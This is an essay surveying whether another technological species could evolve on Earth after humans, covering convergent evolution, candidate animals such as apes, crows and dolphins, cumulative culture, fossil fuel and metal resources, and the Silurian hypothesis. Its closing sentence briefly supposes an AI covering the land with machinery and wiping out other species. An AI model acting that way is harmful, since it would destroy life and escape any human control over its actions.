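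The absence of other civilisations is also uncertain. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that an expanding civilisation must be visible. Searches have found no strong evidence of anyone using energy on the scale of a galaxy, but machines could spread without using that much. The paper recommends looking for small artefacts closer to Earth and mentions a proposal to search images of the Moon for them.

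## Evidence from fossils, living animals and resources on a later technological species

The hard-steps calculations depend on how difficult it was for animals to become intelligent, which we can't infer from the dates alone. Fossils and living animals are more direct evidence, because they show how often other lineages have developed the abilities needed for technology. A successor wouldn't have to look human, as long as it could make tools, improve them over many generations and eventually run an industry.

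### Whether evolution repeats itself

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life would turn out very differently if it started again. His main evidence came from the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of soft-bodied sea animals about 500 million years old. Most died out, and Gould thought the ones that left descendants did so by luck. He saw no reason to expect that replaying "the tape of life" from that point would produce humans again.

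Gould drew on research by another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, as Turner and Margenot note in a review of *The Deep Structure of Biology*. But Conway Morris reached the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he emphasised convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, and flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. He inferred that only a few designs work well, that evolution repeatedly produces them, and that an intelligent, self-aware species was therefore likely to appear eventually.

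The two views are partly compatible. Gould is almost certainly right about particular species, since a bat isn't a bird even though both fly. The biologist Jonathan Losos has documented convergence among *Anolis* lizards for decades, yet Nicholas reports that Losos sides with Gould. Losos also describes experiments in which researchers observe evolution directly, according to the London Review of Books' *Improbable Destinies*, but no experiment could run long enough to produce a new toolmaker.

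Evolution repeats itself most easily when a close relative survives. Big Think describes rails, birds that flew from Madagascar to Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean, where they lost the ability to fly and drowned when the sea rose. After the sea fell, more rails arrived from Madagascar and became flightless too. Losing flight is much simpler than gaining technology, but the case suggests that surviving apes would make a second technological species more likely.

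### Lineweaver's case against a trend towards intelligence

In *Paleontological Tests*, the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver (2007) criticises what he calls the Planet of the Apes hypothesis, the idea that human-like intelligence is so useful that other species would evolve it if humans disappeared.

He objects first to the graphs that seem to show a trend. They usually plot the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. An average living mammal scores 1 and a human about 8. People chose to measure a trait in which humans are extreme, so a graph of human ancestors is almost certain to rise. A graph of nose length in elephant ancestors would also rise, but nobody would conclude from it that evolution favours long noses in general.

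Lineweaver also doubts that large brains evolved independently in different groups. Humans and dolphins had a common ancestor about 85 million years ago, from which both inherited a head, a small brain and the genes that control its growth. Similar changes to the same genes could have enlarged both brains. This shared inheritance is a good reason not to expect intelligence on other planets, which was his main subject. It is also a reason to expect intelligence to evolve again on Earth, since the animals that outlived humanity would still have those genes.

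His argument from isolated continents applies more directly to a successor on Earth. If human-like intelligence were so useful, he writes, we should be able to name creatures that evolved it independently on different continents, and we can't. Australia has been separate for roughly 40 million years and Madagascar for almost 90 million. South America was also an island for tens of millions of years, and none of its animals, which included giant ground sloths, developed industry.

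BBVA OpenMind calls such places natural evolutionary laboratories, though they were small. Before people arrived, New Zealand's only land mammals were bats. Isolation can also favour larger brains. A study of 1,931 bird species, reported in Charuchandra's *Image of the Day*, found that island birds had bigger brains than their mainland counterparts. The continents are therefore evidence against a technological species arising every few tens of millions of years, but only weak evidence against one arising every few hundred million. The slower rate would still leave time for another before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

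### What other animals have and lack

According to *The Cosmic Zoo*, human technology differs from animal tool use because people design tools, teach others to make them, specialise in different crafts and use outside sources of power. Such technology probably requires a complex brain, dexterity, a complex society, a long life and survival beyond the age of reproduction. Several groups of animals meet some of these requirements.

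| Group | Tools | Social learning | Grasping parts | Habitat | Typical lifespan | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes | Yes | Yes | Hands | Land | Decades | Open-ended improvement of tools |
| Crows and parrots | Yes | Yes | Beak and feet | Land and air | Years to decades | Strength, open-ended improvement |
| Dolphins and other whales | A few | Yes | None | Sea | Decades | Hands, fire |
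| Octopuses | Yes | Perhaps a little | Eight arms | Sea | Usually one or two years | Teaching, long lives, fire |
| Elephants | A few | Yes | Trunk | Land | Decades | Regular toolmaking, open-ended improvement |

The apes are closest to meeting all the requirements, but they might not outlive us. The biologist Luc Bussiere (2016) points out in *What species would become dominant on Earth if humans died out?* that every other great ape is endangered or critically endangered. A disease that killed humanity would be especially likely to infect them too. But our disappearance would end hunting and deforestation, so any apes that survived the first few years might recover.

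Bell's *Who Might Replace Us?* describes the writer Alan Weisman's suggestion that baboons could take our place, since they too adapted to life on the savannah. A chimpanzee's brain is about twice as large as a baboon's, so Bell is wrong to say that baboons have the largest brains of any primate except humans. Their advantage is that they are common and can live in many habitats.

Crows and parrots are the best candidates outside the primates for a later technological species. *Children of time* (Mussini, 2023) reviews evidence that their relative brain size and reasoning match those of apes. New Caledonian crows make hooked probes from twigs and leaves. The designs vary from place to place in ways that local conditions don't fully explain, which suggests that the birds have gradually modified an older design. Goffin's cockatoos make three kinds of tool and use them in sequence.

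Mussini concludes that complex technology doesn't require hands like ours. That is convincing for probes but less so for mining or metalwork. A New Caledonian crow weighs about 300 grams, so its descendants would probably have to become much larger, and perhaps give up flight, before they could cut timber or build a furnace.

Dolphins have an encephalization quotient (EQ) of 4 to 5, higher than any non-human primate. They have complex societies, and some groups pass on their own ways of using tools. Female orcas can live for decades after they stop breeding and share what they know with younger relatives. But no animal can light a fire under water, so dolphins could become as intelligent as people and still be unable to smelt copper. Lineweaver adds that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope.

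Octopuses are the best test of whether intelligence can evolve separately, because the last ancestor they shared with vertebrates probably had no brain. They solve puzzles, and one species carries shells to use later as shelter. Lineweaver notes that their line split from ours 600 million years ago and has not produced technology. Mussini replies that octopus intelligence probably developed long after that split, once their ancestors had lost their shells.

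The way octopuses live is a greater obstacle. Nautilus describes them as mostly solitary animals that don't raise their young, so each generation has to learn almost everything again. They would also struggle to move onto land because their copper-based blood carries oxygen less efficiently than ours, according to the octopus researcher Jennifer Mather in Live Science's *When humans are gone, what animals might evolve to have our smarts*.

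Mussini counts at least eight separate origins of social, tool-using intelligence in the past 100 million years: apes, Old World monkeys, New World monkeys, whales, elephants, crows, parrots, and octopuses with their relatives. Innovation, tool use and social learning also tend to occur together. In a review of research on birds and primates, Lefebvre (2013) found that certain brain regions tend to be larger in species with these abilities. Even so, the biologist Anna Dornhaus observes that human-like intelligence is unique on Earth, although good problem-solving is common.

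### Why intelligence was not enough

The ability that other animals mostly lack is cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps the improvements of the last and adds its own. A simple model shows why this is so important. Suppose each generation invents *a* new techniques and forgets a fraction *f* of the old ones. The number of techniques, *S*, stops growing when gains equal losses:

S = a/f

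A species that makes five inventions per generation and forgets half its techniques each generation levels off at 10 techniques. If it forgets a tenth, it levels off at 50, and if it forgets a hundredth, at 500. Doubling the number of inventions only doubles the total, so learning accurately can matter more than being inventive. For an octopus that learns nothing from its parents, the fraction forgotten, *f*, is 1, and each generation has only what it invents itself.

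Techniques also lead to new techniques. If the rate of invention is *b* times the existing stock, the stock grows when *b* is greater than *f* and shrinks when *b* is smaller. A species just below this threshold might have nearly the same brain as one just above it but never develop technology. This could explain why several groups have had most of the ingredients for technology for millions of years without developing it.

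The human lineage developed technology gradually. Neanderthals used fire, made tools with several parts and wore ornaments, and Mussini thinks their technology was broadly similar to that of our own species until quite late. No one knows whether they could have built an industrial civilisation. Mussini notes that modern people evolved from the first members of the human lineage in less than 10 million years.

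Even modern humans took a long time to start farming. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and started farming about 12,000 years ago, after some 96 per cent of its history so far. In 2001, Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger proposed that the ice-age climate had made farming impossible. It was dry and changed too quickly for people to rely on crops, and the air contained less of the carbon dioxide that plants need. Once the climate became warmer and steadier, people began to farm separately in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas.

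Climate can't be the whole explanation. An earlier warm period began about 130,000 years ago and lasted more than 10,000 years, but nobody is known to have farmed during it. There may still have been too few people, or they may have known too little about plants and storage. Farming later began several times within a few thousand years, which suggests that it is likely once a species has cumulative culture and a suitable climate. But all the farmers were human, so their success is weak evidence of what another species would do.

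Farming alone doesn't lead to industry either. Some ants have grown fungi for tens of millions of years, but they do it mainly by instinct and don't improve their methods by teaching one another. Among humans, farming began independently several times, but sustained industrial growth began only once, in Britain, and then spread too fast for anyone to start it separately. Ironworkers in eleventh-century China used coal, but no industrial revolution followed. A later species could therefore be intelligent and farm successfully for a very long time without industrializing.

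### Fuel and metal for a second industry

Humanity has used up many of the most accessible resources. In the old industrial regions, miners have taken much of the coal that people could dig with hand tools. Nineteenth-century miners often worked ores containing several per cent copper, while many mines today work ores containing less than 1 per cent. These losses could be serious for human survivors who tried to rebuild within a few centuries, but they matter much less for a species that takes millions of years to evolve.

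| Resource | What people have done | Time to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Taken many shallow seams, but left most of the total | Usually tens of millions of years |
| Oil | Drained many shallow fields | Usually millions to tens of millions of years |
| Copper | Mined most of the rich ores near the surface | A few million years or more |
| Iron | Mined large deposits, but left far more | Small bog deposits in decades; the largest kind won't form again |
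| Wood | Cleared many forests | Decades to centuries |

Erosion can expose existing coal, so a later species wouldn't have to wait for more to form. At 30 metres per million years, a fairly ordinary rate, erosion would remove 300 metres of rock in 10 million years and expose seams that are now deep underground. Known reserves of about a trillion tonnes exceed all the coal people have burned so far, though a civilisation that kept mining before it died out would leave less. New coal could also form. Wyoming's huge deposits are only about 60 million years old, so coal was still forming long after the ancient swamps that supplied Britain were gone.

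New copper deposits would form fairly quickly where mountains are rising. The Grasberg deposit in Indonesia, one of the largest in the world, is only about 3 million years old. The largest iron deposits formed more than 1.8 billion years ago, when the oceans contained much less oxygen, and they won't form again on a planet with breathable air. But iron makes up about 5 per cent of the Earth's crust, so iron shortages are unlikely.

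A species without coal would find it much harder to build large-scale industry. Britain mined about 60 million tonnes of coal in 1850. If each hectare of woodland grew five tonnes of dry wood a year, replacing that coal with wood would have required about 18 million hectares, or more than three-quarters of Great Britain. Coal may not be essential, since water and wind power could have helped and Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal. But industry would probably grow more slowly or stay smaller without it.

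Our ruins would help only a successor that evolved soon after us. Steel rusts, but rust is a rich iron ore, and abandoned cities would contain more copper than most natural deposits. Weisman imagines that "ready-made tools" might speed up the intellectual development of any creature that dug them up. This is possible for descendants of baboons a few hundred thousand years from now, although they would still need to learn what the objects were for. After 10 million years, erosion would have destroyed most cities and sediment would have buried many of the rest. Our ruins would be of little use to a species that evolved that late, though our mining would also do it little harm.

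### What an earlier industrial species would have left

If another industrial species had lived on Earth before us, technological intelligence would be much more repeatable than it seems. In *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank ask whether geologists could detect such a species. They named the hypothesis after intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*. They define an industrial civilisation as one that uses external energy on a global scale, which humans have done for only about 300 years.

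Bones and buildings would be poor evidence of an ancient civilisation. We have found only a few thousand nearly complete skeletons from all the dinosaurs that ever lived, so a species that had existed only as long as ours might have left no fossils that anyone has found. Cities cover less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface. The oldest large area of exposed land, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old, and the ocean floor holds no sediment older than about 170 million years. Schmidt and Frank conclude that we would be unlikely to find objects or bodies from a civilisation more than about 4 million years old.

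Chemical traces would be more widespread. Burning fossil fuels changes the ratio of carbon isotopes in the oceans, fertiliser changes the ratio of nitrogen isotopes, and mining puts more metal into coastal mud. These traces would form a layer only a few centimetres thick. They would also resemble those left by natural events such as the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum 56 million years ago, when carbon entered the air and oceans within perhaps 5,000 years and temperatures rose by 5 to 7 °C. Rocks of that age usually can't show whether a change took a few centuries or a few thousand years.

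Some traces would be harder to mistake for natural ones. Plastics and synthetic molecules might last in sediment, though nobody knows for how long. A large nuclear war could leave plutonium-244, which has a half-life of 80.8 million years, so more than 60 per cent of the plutonium-244 from a war 56 million years ago would remain today. But another species might never have made plastics or nuclear weapons, and might have relied on solar or water power. A long-lived civilisation probably has to pollute less, so it wouldn't necessarily leave a larger trace than a short-lived one.

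The absence of known traces is therefore only weak evidence against a brief civilisation in the distant past. Schmidt and Frank strongly doubt that one existed, but they warn that almost any strange layer could be made to fit the idea. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests looking for unusual structures left by large mines. People have already dug through 300-million-year-old coal seams on several continents without finding any confirmed prehuman tunnels. This counts against an earlier species that mined the same coal, but not against one that lived before the coal formed or used other fuel.

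Mussini's test is more informative because it is based on a civilisation's ancestors. The fossil record misses many species but is fairly good at recording whole families, and a technological species should have had relatives with unusually large brains, as humans do. The brainiest dinosaurs, the troodontids, had brains similar in size to those of ostriches and chickens, relative to their bodies. Mammals began to evolve relatively larger brains only about 10 million years after the non-avian dinosaurs died out. Mussini concludes that humans are probably the first technological species on Earth.

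### MacAskill's caution and Mussini's optimism

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill accepts that evolution might have enough time to produce another species that could replace humanity, but he doesn't think we can rely on it. Some of the steps that led to humans may have been extremely improbable, and the apparent absence of alien civilisations is a reason to take that possibility seriously. He also warns that burning the most accessible coal could make recovery harder after a collapse, though this warning concerns human survivors rather than a later species.

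The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, similarly told Big Think that the chance of something re-evolving is real but "much smaller" than people imagine. The same article calls the return of intelligence within 500 million years an "overwhelmingly safe bet", but gives no estimate of how likely the last step was.

Mussini has a better argument for optimism. He thinks humans are "unlikely to be the last" technological species on Earth, and that several living groups could in principle produce another within about 10 million years. He compares the evolution of intelligence to a random walk in which each lineage's intelligence can rise or fall but can't go below zero, so the highest values tend to increase over time. If the number of lineages also grows, more of them will reach any given level. On this view, technological intelligence appeared recently because random changes took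 a long time to produce it, and later technological species should appear more and more often.

This explanation depends on the number of species continuing to grow. Mussini cites evidence that diversity has risen exponentially except during mass extinctions, but other palaeontologists think it levels off. Humanity is now reducing the number of species, and whatever drives us extinct might reduce it further. The random walk also more easily explains how large brains become common than how a species crosses the threshold to cumulative culture.

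The biggest disagreement is over what the human case shows. Mussini treats our rapid evolution from apes as evidence that the last step is easy. But the observer selection effect applies here too, so even our quick success is weak evidence of that. MacAskill's caution makes more sense if one discounts the human case for this reason.

No other living animal has developed an industry, but this doesn't show whether one eventually would. On Mussini's dates, parrots, crows, dolphins, elephants, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys have had relatively advanced intelligence for a combined total of roughly 100 million years. If each of these six groups took 500 million years, on average, to produce a technological species, there would be about an 82 per cent chance that none had done so yet. At that rate, at least one would almost certainly do so if all six survived for another billion years.

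If the average were instead a trillion years for each group, the lack of success so far would be almost guaranteed, and the chance of any success in the next billion years would be only about 0.6 per cent. The record of living animals fits both possibilities well, although a successor is nearly inevitable under the first and very unlikely under the second.

Both calculations assume that all six groups survive, which an AI that covered the land with machinery could prevent.
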